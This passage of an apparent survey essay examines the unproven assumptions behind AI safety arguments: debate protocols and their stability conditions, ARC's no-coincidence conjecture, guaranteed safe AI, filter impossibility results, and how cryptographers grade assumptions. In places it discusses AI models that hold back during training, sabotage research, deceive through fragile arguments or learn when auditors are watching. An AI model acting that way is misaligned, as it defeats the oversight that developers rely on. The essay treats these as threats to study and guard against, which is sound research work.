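The loss is limited to usefulness only if doing nothing is safe. In the sketch, the company uses a paper only if it passes all n debates, so a missing answer leaves the company without a paper. A company might instead use debate to test warnings, such as a claim that a program contains a hidden backdoor. If the claim were true but the only argument for it was fragile, it would fail the debate, and the developer would have to treat the program as suspect even though the warning had failed.

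One way of repairing instability requires a new safety assumption, that every judgement in an argument has enough independent evidence behind it. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that, under this assumption, majority voting over the evidence gives a stable version of the argument. But if five studies all relied on the same bad dataset, they may outnumber the accurate evidence, and the vote will then produce a stable argument for a false conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge can tell when pieces of evidence are independent.

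### Newer protocols

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Its opponent then either shows that the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the prover loses, or picks a subclaim for the next round.

Suppose a claim is true if most published papers in a field correctly support it, and the prover says that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, the prover must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers, so an opponent who checks one of the supposedly supporting papers at random has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a lie. If the prover instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, one bad paper could overturn the majority. The opponent might then have to check all 50 to find it, but could instead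 object to how the prover broke down the claim.

A quantity called fractional block sensitivity, b, generalises this. It is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Even without knowing where the flaw is, the opponent can always pick subclaims so that it has at least a 1/b chance of following a lie in each round, and at least a 1/bᵈ chance over d rounds. With b = 4 and a hypothetical depth of five rounds, it would catch the lie about once in 1,024 debates, while a full search of 99 subclaims per round would cover about 9.5 billion branches.

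The new guarantee is stronger in two ways. It holds for each question, whereas the 2025 theorem holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training much more stable. Training still has to find the honest strategies, so the result doesn't provide the exploration guarantees that claim 1 needs.

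They also proved that any protocol that learns about human judgement only by asking for verdicts needs on the order of bᵈ of them to find a flaw. Within that model, no set of rules can remove the stability assumption, so a better protocol would have to use some further knowledge of how people judge. In the RSA-2048 debate, the prover who claims the number has no factors would lose for relying on too many fragile subclaims. An honest prover with a long proof in which every step matters would lose for the same reason, as Barnes and Christiano had feared.

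*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of which is truthful. In its protocols, a single AI instead has to convince a verifier, who spot-checks a few of the human judgements behind the answer. This works if changing a small fraction of those judgements would not change the answer. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can work for all computations, because if the answer depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

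The stability assumption returns here in another form, and if it fails, the protocol is less safe. The verifier accepts an answer if nearly all the judgements behind it are correct. If the answer is fragile, a dishonest AI could change the one judgement that matters, and the spot check would probably miss it. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the opponent can expose a fragile argument. A reviewer therefore has to ask what an assumption does in each protocol. Some single-AI protocols also protect only against a prover with limited computing power, which adds a hardness assumption from cryptography.

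*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with a billion steps, the judge reads about 33 bits. The result is encouraging about human time, but it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments because it assumes all-powerful debaters, so the opponent can always find the wrong step.

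### What the other assumptions cost

Most of the other assumptions in the 2025 safety case protect safety. The table classifies each for the case as written, with prover-estimator debate.

| Assumption | Claim | Kind | What its failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The debaters have not avoided rewarding strategies | 1 | Empirical | Safety |
| An estimator with feasible computing power can answer any obfuscated argument | 2 | Mathematical; proved asymptotically | Safety |
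| The estimator knows what the prover knows | 2 | Empirical | Safety |
| The prover can answer its own subclaims | 2 | Empirical | Usefulness |
| Stable arguments exist for the questions asked | 2 | Mathematical for a given breakdown; empirical for how often | Usefulness |
| Exhaustive argument leads to the truth | 2 | Modelling | Either |
| Judges make few systematic errors | 2 | Empirical | Safety |
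| Continued training keeps up with changes in the work | 3 | Empirical | Safety |
| Sabotage takes many bad actions | 4 | Modelling | Safety |

The entry for exhaustive argument is "either" because the assumption can fail in two ways. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument, which would make debate less useful. An experienced researcher's sense of which experiment to run next might be one example. A false conclusion might also have a convincing argument, for example if a term changes its meaning from one branch to another. The judge sees only the end of one branch, so it may miss the change. An older technique, cross-examination, catches such inconsistencies by questioning copies of a debater, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

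The assumption about shared knowledge is easy to miss. In the discussion under the 2025 post, a commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, which in practice means using the same model or similar ones. A stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't handle. Irving was surprised that the paper had never used the word "heuristic". He and his colleagues had assumed for years that the debaters had similar abilities, but hadn't spelled it out.

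The low-stakes assumption limits where the argument applies. Buhl and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. If it does, claim 4 is false by definition, and claim 3 loses its support because retraining can't undo a catastrophe. They suggest running debates on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, though they are far from confident that this would be enough. For now, they see the argument's main use in early, carefully contained systems that do alignment research.

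That use depends heavily on the human judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but a shared bias would not. A developer could compare verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but good judgement there may not carry over to messier questions. Buhl and colleagues also don't know how small the systematic error would have to be, and they expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. When another commenter asked what the protocol does about a consistent human bias, Irving answered that such a bias could make the full computation M unsafe even without debate. His example was automated safety research, where "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

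## Conjectures about explaining neural networks and modelling the world

Debate depends heavily on human judges. Two other families of proposal rely more on mathematics, but their guarantees would still rest on unproven assumptions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in guaranteed safe AI want to prove that a system's actions are safe within a formal model of the world.

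### Estimates that are not proofs

A model that would cause a catastrophe once in a trillion tasks will almost certainly pass a million tests. A proof could rule out the catastrophe, but nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network. ARC proposes an alternative called a heuristic argument, a chain of reasoning that leads to a best guess and that later discoveries can overturn.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from something mathematicians already do. When they know how likely two events are but not how the events are related, they multiply the probabilities. For example, a number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so there should be roughly N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by two) below N. For N = 1,000,000, this gives about 5,200 pairs, but the true count is 8,169. The estimate is low partly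 because if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. The known corrections of this sort add about 30%. Most of the remaining gap arises because primes are denser among smaller numbers.

The same reasoning can go badly wrong, because its probabilities account for bad luck but not for connections that nobody has noticed. For example, it gives a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one. One number in each such pair is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

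Some connections are much harder to notice. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular algebraic formula. The heuristic does not account for this, so it predicts that a solution almost surely exists, with about three expected among values up to a million. But for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988.

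Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator that has all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors easily. Even a good estimator could be misled, because a valid argument can happen to push an estimate the wrong way, and someone who picks arguments to mislead it will usually succeed.

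### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme depends on surprising behaviour having an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, most mathematicians would expect to find out why. Eric Neyman published a formal version of the principle in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* in February 2025.

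The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are built from small gates whose every step can be undone. The circuit takes in 3n bits and puts out 3n bits. Call it zero-avoiding if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture says that there is a program V, running in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input), which reads a circuit and a string of advice, such that

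- for every zero-avoiding circuit, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Zero-avoidance is an outrageous coincidence because so many inputs could spoil it. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if the circuit shuffles them like a random permutation, each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that ends the same way. The chance that none of them does is

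(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and about a million of them should produce a matching output. The chance that none does is around one in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of three-bit gates, which allows fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ circuits of this size, so we should not expect even one to be zero-avoiding by chance.

Yet such circuits exist. One flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. Real circuits are not quite random permutations, and this one is zero-avoiding for an obvious reason. The conjecture is that every zero-avoiding circuit is so for some reason that a short message can convey. V can't rely on testing inputs, because only one in 2ⁿ would reveal a failure, and for n = 200 no computer could try enough of them.

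The 99% figure matters because if V had to reject every circuit that isn't zero-avoiding, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most theorists think this is false, and so does ARC. The weaker version lets V accept circuits that only might be zero-avoiding. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no discernible pattern has about a 37% chance of being zero-avoiding, so pointing out the untouched bits should be enough for V to accept it. The advice has to make it plausible that the circuit is zero-avoiding, but doesn't have to prove it.

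### What ARC has riding on it

The forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls belief in the conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for belief in ARC's agenda. If the conjecture is true, V would be a step towards the estimator ARC wants. If it is false, ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) similarly would take a proof as evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, and a refutation as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, including inside AI models.

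Even if the conjecture is true, ARC would still be far from a safety guarantee. The conjecture is about reversible circuits, so Dunbar and Aaronson propose a version for neural networks with random weights. In this version, the coincidence would be that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative. That is surprising only if different inputs give nearly independent outputs. Using an approximation for wide networks, they show that the outputs are nearly independent exactly when the function each neuron applies is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but the widely used ReLU must be shifted to meet it. These networks are also untrained, whereas a safety case is about a trained network.

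Short advice could also exist, as conjectured, without anyone being able to find it. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, says he thinks it "very likely" that all computational phenomena have good explanations. But he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%.

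These figures suggest that a proof would change the chance of success less than a refutation would. If "very likely" means 90% (an invented figure) and ARC cannot reach its goals without explanations, proving that explanations exist would raise the 10% chance of success to only about 11%, while disproving it would reduce the chance to zero. Most of the doubt is about whether ARC can find the explanations. Christiano says that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months, which is unusually specific for research of this kind.

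### Evidence for the conjecture and against it

ARC's main evidence is the history of mathematics and physics, in which people have nearly always explained surprising patterns eventually. This is a biased sample. One critic in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* argued that mathematicians study unusually orderly things, and that most true statements have no shorter explanation than "we checked it and its true". ARC replied that the conjecture doesn't cover such ordinary facts. If somebody examines a thousand statements, a few one-in-a-thousand coincidences should turn up for no reason. ARC chose zero-avoidance because it is too unlikely to occur by chance in any circuit, however many one examines. This seems a fair answer to the argument from sheer numbers, but it doesn't show that patterns too unlikely to be chance have short explanations.

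ARC has also experimented with small reversible circuits. When it drew zero-avoiding ones at random, it was obvious from looking at them why they had this property. That is encouraging, but such reasons are easier to spot in small circuits. ARC proved a similar principle for triangles in random networks of points and lines. When a network has far too many triangles, a short message can always show why, and almost no random network has such a message. ARC regards this result as relatively uninteresting because the setting is too simple. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

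The conjecture is still open in late 2026. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form implies much stronger ones. This makes the conjecture more useful but no more certain. Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit is zero-avoiding by pure luck. A developer who relied on the conjecture might therefore never have a proof of it.

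The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved on to a related conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for any type of network, some method of analysing the weights estimates average behaviour at least as well as random sampling does. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer illustrates the idea by asking what share of whole numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If 600 of 1,000 sampled numbers do, sampling gives an estimate of 60%. ARC's kind of estimator starts by presuming that half do and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers it has checked, so its estimate stays close to 50%. It never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, which is the assumption a deceptive model would exploit.

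Winer's estimator assumes that different numbers are unrelated in this respect, which he says would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The hypothesis implies that the even and odd cases balance about as closely as fair coin tosses would, which is what the estimate needs, though full independence is a stronger claim.

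ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on average for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into them, and an estimator needs advice about that structure. Winer writes that ARC doesn't yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines.

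The last condition, "according to the world model", carries much of the load. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of violating the specification is at most ε in the model. Let η be the most by which the model understates the real chance, over all the plans the system might choose. Then

P(violation in the real world) ≤ ε + η.

A perfect proof can reduce ε to zero, but it has no effect on η. In the earlier insulin pump example, if the model leaves out Bluetooth, a flawless proof that the pump never gives an overdose doesn't cover a remote attack. The specification can also fail separately, by permitting something harmful.

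The phrase "over all the plans" also matters, because a system that searches for plans may find the model's mistakes. Suppose a system considers 10,000 plans. Ten safe plans pass the verifier, and so do ten dangerous ones, because the model omits the danger. The model is wrong about only one plan in a thousand, yet half of the approved plans are dangerous. If skipping a precaution against the omitted danger also saves resources, the system will tend to choose a dangerous plan.

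Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argued that strong proofs about AI in the physical world are out of reach for the foreseeable future. For instance, nobody has rules or measurements complete enough to predict what a new molecule will do in a human body. AI has since made proving much easier, but Dickson's objection was mainly about the accuracy of models of the physical world, which better proofs don't improve.

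Proponents reply that a world model need not be complete. It can allow a range of outcomes wherever people are unsure, and the proof must then cover the whole range. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events and hand control to a simpler backup system when they diverge. Engineers can also begin with narrow settings that have good models, such as a power grid. These measures are sensible, but each has a drawback or relies on a further assumption. A model that allows every outcome is certainly adequate, but no useful action can be proved safe in it. A monitor helps only if it detects the divergence before the damage occurs.

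*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single world model with many theories, each with a probability that changes as evidence comes in. If the true theory is among them and starts with probability p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, its probability never falls below δp. The system can therefore block any action that looks too dangerous under any theory still above that level. For illustration, if p were one in a million and δ were 1%, an action could be blocked because of a theory with a probability of just over one in a hundred million. That might leave the system with very few permitted actions. The theorem still assumes that the true theory is on the list, so a safety argument that uses it has to assume that the list is adequate, instead of assuming that a single model is.

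### Impossibility results have assumptions too

Pessimistic conclusions can also depend on unproven claims. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) studied filters that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. They proved that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that in one natural setting filtering outputs is also infeasible. Both results assume that certain cryptographic problems are hard. They also concern models that could exist, so they don't prove that filters fail on any particular commercial system.

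Some results in this area need no unproven assumption. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) prove outright that every classification task a machine can learn efficiently has either an attack that fools all defenders with much less computing power or a defence that withstands all attackers with much less. Their proof that this fails for some tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, assumes several kinds of advanced cryptography. For another result, they replaced an earlier paper's assumption with a weaker one, that secure public-key encryption exists, so fewer discoveries could undermine the result.

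A negative result of this kind also shapes ARC's plans. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that, in Winer's description, no feasible analysis of the code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone could scramble a network's weights like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

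If a hardness assumption turned out to be false, as several did in 2026, an impossibility result that relied on it would lose its proof. That would not show that a working filter is possible, because somebody would still have to build one and there might be some other obstacle. If obfuscation proved impossible, ARC would have less reason to watch training, but large networks would be no easier to understand.

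The damage also depends on what the result assumes. Many results require only that some secure scheme of a given type exists, so breaking one scheme does not invalidate them, although it should lower confidence in other schemes of that type. The speed of the attack matters too. Suppose, for illustration, that a new attack takes a datacentre a week. It would expose bank records that must stay secret for years, but a filter that has to answer within a second could not use it.

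A developer should be especially careful about citing an impossibility result as a reason not to build a safeguard. If the underlying assumption is false, the developer may have given up a filter that would have worked. Discovering that the assumption is false could also weaken existing safeguards. For instance, an efficient way to predict pseudorandom generators would remove one obstacle to filtering, but it would also let the research agent in the earlier example work out when the auditors were looking.

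## What makes one cryptographic assumption better than another

Cryptographers need unproven assumptions, so they have spent decades arguing about which ones to trust. Several of their criteria also apply to alignment. Knowing how a security proof works helps explain why they chose these criteria.

### Definition, assumption, reduction

A security proof starts with a definition of what an attacker must not be able to do, and that definition is hard to get right. In 1979 Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, the inventors of RSA encryption, described a way to play poker over a communication line without a trusted dealer. Richard Lipton recalls in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) that he noticed as soon as he got the paper that the encryption hid each card's number but preserved one arithmetical property of it, so a player could learn something about the other's hand. Under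 a definition that only ruled out recovering the whole card, this leak would not have counted as a break.

Cryptographers usually call a digital signature scheme secure if an attacker who has obtained signatures on messages of its choice still can't sign a new message. Proving that a scheme meets this definition requires a hardness assumption, the claim that no feasible computation solves a given problem. The proof uses a reduction, which turns any successful attacker into a program that solves the problem.

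A scheme called Full Domain Hash is one of the simplest examples. The signer publishes a function f that anyone can compute but only the signer, who has a secret key, can invert. In RSA, f raises a number to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after division by a product of two secret primes. A public hash function h turns any message m into a random-looking number h(m), and the signature is

s = f⁻¹(h(m)).

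Anyone can check the signature by confirming that f(s) = h(m). Now suppose that some program, the forger, can sign a new message without the key. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway showed how to use it to invert f at any given number y:

1. Run the forger, and answer its requests for hash values with made-up numbers.
2. Guess in advance which request will be for the message it ends up forging, and answer that one with y.
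3. For every other message, pick a random number r and answer f(r). If the forger later asks for that message's signature, hand over r, which is valid because f(r) is the message's hash.
4. If the guess was right, the forged signature is f⁻¹(y), the number wanted.

The procedure never uses the secret key. If inverting f is infeasible, so is forgery.

The first step treats h as a random oracle, a perfectly random function whose answers the reduction can choose. Real hash functions are fixed programs, so the proof also relies on a modelling assumption. Goldreich, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, argues that, in theory, success in such an idealised model is only a sanity check. Koblitz and Menezes are usually harsher critics of proofs, but in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) they object less to this assumption, writing that the only known failures are contrived schemes that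 no one would use.

### What a loose reduction costs

The reduction succeeds only if its guess is right. If the forger requests q hash values, that happens about once in q runs. Koblitz and Menezes measure such losses by the tightness gap,

T′ε / Tε′,

where the forger takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction takes time T′ and succeeds with probability ε′. Here the gap is about q.

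By the usual estimate, inverting RSA with a 3,072-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is infeasible. The proof turns a forger that takes t steps and computes q hashes into a way to invert RSA in about t × q steps. The forger can compute hashes by itself, so q may be nearly as large as t. The proof then guarantees only that t² is at least 2¹²⁸, which means forgery takes at least 2⁶⁴ steps. A thousand graphics processors could compute that many hashes in a few weeks. For the same proof to guarantee 2¹²⁸ steps, the signer would need a key of about 15,360 bits, and signing would take roughly a hundred times as long.

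Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a better reduction for RSA. It plants disguised copies of y in about one in every qₛ answers, where qₛ is the number of signatures the forger asks for. The forger has about a 37% chance of never asking for a signature on a planted message, and its forgery has a 1/qₛ chance of being for one, so the gap is roughly qₛ. Signatures have to come from the real signer, so qₛ is much smaller than q. With a billion signatures (an invented figure), the new proof raises the guarantee from 2⁶⁴ steps to about 2⁹⁸, although the scheme itself is unchanged.

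Some gaps are enormous. A theorem by Oded Regev supports much of lattice-based cryptography, the leading replacement for RSA. Koblitz and Menezes report that its gap is 2⁵⁰⁴ for one reasonable choice of parameters. The bound for prover-estimator debate has a similar loss, a factor of 2¹⁶⁰⁰.

A loose reduction can leave room for a real weakness, though it doesn't show that a scheme is weak, since someone may find a tighter one. The designers of MQDSS, a signature scheme submitted to an American standards competition, had an asymptotic reduction and chose parameters that were supposed to require 2¹²⁸ operations to break. In 2019 two researchers presented an attack that took 2⁹⁵, about nine billion times fewer. The reduction was still correct, and it had come with a warning that it supported no claim about specific parameters.

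### Could anyone show that it is false?

Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) begins with a cryptographer, Alice, who has invented a signature scheme. Her proof that the scheme is secure assumes, in effect, that someone who has seen many of its signatures can't produce another. Her colleague Bob wonders whether this is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure. Naor proposes ranking assumptions by how easily a public challenge could expose them as false.

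The challenge has to be winnable. An assumption may count as false if an attacker can break even one key in a billion, but few people would work for a prize at those odds. The challenge must therefore offer about a billion instances. For factoring, the organisers need only publish a short rule that defines a huge set of numbers, and the solver wins by factoring any of them. The two primes prove that the number was a valid target. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for the problem of inverting RSA, so the organisers would have to generate and publish about a billion instances.

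| Assumption | Naor's class | What a challenge requires |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a product of two large random primes is infeasible | Efficiently falsifiable | A short puzzle with a quick check |
| Inverting the RSA function is infeasible | Falsifiable | A list whose length grows with the rarity of the breakable keys |
| "Difference RSA": given many pairs of numbers whose RSA values differ by D, finding another pair is infeasible | Somewhat falsifiable | Running the attacker's program |
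| "Knowledge of exponent": anyone who produces a certain kind of pair knows a certain secret | None of these | No known way to tell whether the attacker has won |

Naor classifies the security of a pseudorandom generator as falsifiable if the organisers can keep secret which strings came from the generator. So the hardness assumption behind the random audits in the earlier research-agent example is fairly good.

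The ranking leaves out a lot, as Naor says, including how long people have tried and failed to refute an assumption. That history matters for AES, the standard cipher for bulk encryption. Naor knew of no assumption behind AES simpler than "this scheme is secure", but the alternatives with better assumptions were several orders of magnitude slower. People adopted AES, and they trusted it because attempts to break it had failed.

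### Independent, explicit and widely used

Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, complained that new assumptions were multiplying and that some were hard to separate from the schemes they supported. Their main principle is that a hardness assumption should be independent of the construction, since otherwise the proof may do little more than restate its conclusion. They worried that breaking a "provably secure" scheme, which had once required a mathematical breakthrough, might soon not require one.

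Koblitz and Menezes argue that few people will try to solve an obscure problem that appears in only one security proof. If a solution doesn't break the scheme itself, the scheme's promoters can publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption, and a year's work on the old problem no longer matters. The absence of attacks is therefore poor evidence that the problem is hard. Koblitz and Menezes recommend problems whose solution would also break the scheme.

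Goldreich asks authors to state the assumption every time they state the result, writing "we have P, assuming A" and never just "we have P". He pictures the field as a graph with arrows from assumptions to the things they make possible. He also warns that the theoretical order of assumptions may not be the right order for an engineer, who has to assume that a particular key length will withstand the computers of a particular time. That assumption goes well beyond anything in the theorem.

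Assumptions that many schemes share attract more scrutiny. Barak (2017), in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, credits reductions with basing the security of a great many schemes on a few simple, well-studied problems. But many schemes can then fail together. Barak counts only two major families of public-key systems, one based on factoring and related problems and the other on lattices and error-correcting codes. Private-key encryption has many more candidates to fall back on.

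### When no falsifiable assumption will do

Some goals seem to require an assumption from the bottom of Naor's table. The standard example of such an assumption is knowledge of exponent. Two numbers, g and h = gˣ, are public, while x is secret, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The task is to produce a pair (gᶻ, hᶻ) for some z. For example, modulo 23 with g = 2 and h = 8, choosing z = 5 gives the pair (9, 16). The only conceivable method is to pick z and compute the pair from it. The assumption is that for every feasible program that outputs such pairs, another feasible program outputs the same pairs together with z.

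This claim seems hard to refute. If a critic presented a program that produced valid pairs by some unexplained method, a defender could reply that a program for recovering z exists but nobody has found it yet. In *It's Not The Assumption, It's The Reduction*, Canetti calls such claims "holes" in a reduction rather than assumptions, because the proof omits one of its own steps.

Gentry and Wichs (2010), in *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions*, explain why cryptographers keep using unfalsifiable assumptions. They call an assumption falsifiable if it can be stated as a game in which an efficient referee can tell whether the attacker has won, and nearly all the usual assumptions qualify. A succinct non-interactive argument, which some cryptocurrencies use, is a short certificate that a long computation came out as claimed. Others can check it much faster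 than they could redo the computation. Gentry and Wichs proved that no black-box reduction can derive the security of such certificates from any falsifiable assumption. A black-box reduction uses the attacker only by giving it inputs and reading its outputs, as the reduction for Full Domain Hash does.

The result leaves three options: a more unusual kind of proof, an idealised model such as the random oracle, or an assumption that isn't falsifiable. *The Hunting of the SNARK* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) takes the third option, but with a better assumption than was previously available. The only earlier candidate outside the random oracle model relied on an elaborate assumption made for one protocol. The paper replaces that with a general assumption about hash functions, which is still a knowledge assumption but depends less on the construction.

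The barrier may be avoidable, since the original proof concerns attackers who choose which false statement to certify after seeing the system's public setup data. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) shows similar barriers for attackers who must choose beforehand, but only when the setup data are short and the reduction meets certain restrictions. These results also rest on unproven hardness assumptions.

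Gentry and Wichs's definition of falsifiable is looser than Naor's, because their referee may interact with the attacker at length. By their definition, even "this signature scheme is secure" is falsifiable. Their test therefore can't replace Goldwasser and Kalai's requirement that an assumption be independent of the scheme it supports.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes call "provable security" an oxymoron. To most people, "proof" means both certainty and something too technical for outsiders to question. Koblitz and Menezes prefer "argument" because people feel freer to disagree with one.

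In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of security for the way two Bluetooth devices agree on a key. Each device sends the other a point on a curve, and their owner then confirms that both screens show the same six-digit number. In Lindell's version this number depended on both coordinates of each point, but real devices computed it from only one. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an intruder could set the other coordinate to zero without changing the number on the screen. A quarter of the time, both devices then agreed on a key of zero, which the intruder also knew. The attack worked on every Bluetooth implementation.

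Many proofs are wrong. Koblitz and Menezes list ten notable ones, seven of them from cryptography's two most prestigious conferences. An error in the proof for OAEP, a standard way of preparing messages for RSA encryption, went unnoticed for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes blame the pressure to publish quickly and reviewers who aren't expected to read the appendix, where the proofs usually are.

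Defenders reply that people can use a proof to decide where to look for weaknesses. Barak argues that reductions helped turn cryptography from a craft like alchemy into a science with precisely stated conjectures. In *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, Wikström (2019) points out that breaking one assumption can reduce trust in any other, but thinks the approach remains sound if people choose assumptions with care. Koblitz and Menezes grant much of this. They write that proofs rule out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others and on the assumptions.

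The two sides disagree more about what to call a reduction than about what it establishes. The defenders' case depends on people examining the assumptions that a proof identifies, which Koblitz and Menezes say often doesn't happen. Their case is also limited because the fatal simplifications in the Bluetooth and WPA2 proofs weren't listed as assumptions.

### Grading the alignment assumptions

The table grades four assumptions from the debate safety case and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) programme on these criteria, with factoring for comparison. The grades are judgements.

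| Assumption | Could a checkable challenge refute it? | Simple? | Independent of the proposal? | Used by others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very widely |
| Most questions have a stable breakdown | Only one breakdown at a time | Yes | Partly | Related debate protocols |
| The model has not avoided rewarding strategies | Yes, if someone can find a better strategy | Fairly | Mostly | Other methods that train with rewards |
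| Judges make few systematic errors | Only where the answers are known | No, because nobody knows how few is enough | Yes | Most training on human feedback |
| Zero-avoiding circuits have short explanations (the no-coincidence conjecture) | No | Yes | Yes | A few researchers |

Stability is hard to refute in the form a useful debate system needs, which is that nearly every question has *some* stable breakdown. For a given breakdown, stability is a single inequality, and a critic who knows how the subclaims determine the main claim can refute it by finding a small change in the subclaims that affects the main claim too much. But showing that fifty breakdowns of a question are unstable doesn't rule out a stable fifty-first. A defender of the knowledge-of-exponent assumption can make the same kind of reply. As for independence, the stability condition refers to the protocol's own subclaims,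 but it is a version of a more general idea, sensitivity to small errors, that other protocols also need.

The exploration guarantee is easier to refute. A critic can do so by producing a strategy that earns much more reward than the trained model gets, and anyone can check this by running more debates. Buhl and colleagues consider it an advantage that the claim concerns measurable reward and needs no definition of scheming. However, the model itself is probably best able to find the missing strategy, and the assumption matters because the model might be holding back. Buhl and colleagues suggest estimating how much reward the suspect model should have found by letting a trusted model make many attempts. A trusted model has no reason to hold back, but it may be less capable, in which case its failure to find a better strategy is weak evidence that none exists.

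The assumption about judges is that a model imitates human judges accurately and that those humans are right. A developer can check the first part against real verdicts, at least if the model isn't deliberately misleading. In mathematics a referee can decide the second part, but in most research the referee would be another human, who might have the same bias. Naor asked in 2003 for falsifiable assumptions about what human users can do. For debate, no experiment can show that the judges make too much systematic error until we know how much is tolerable.

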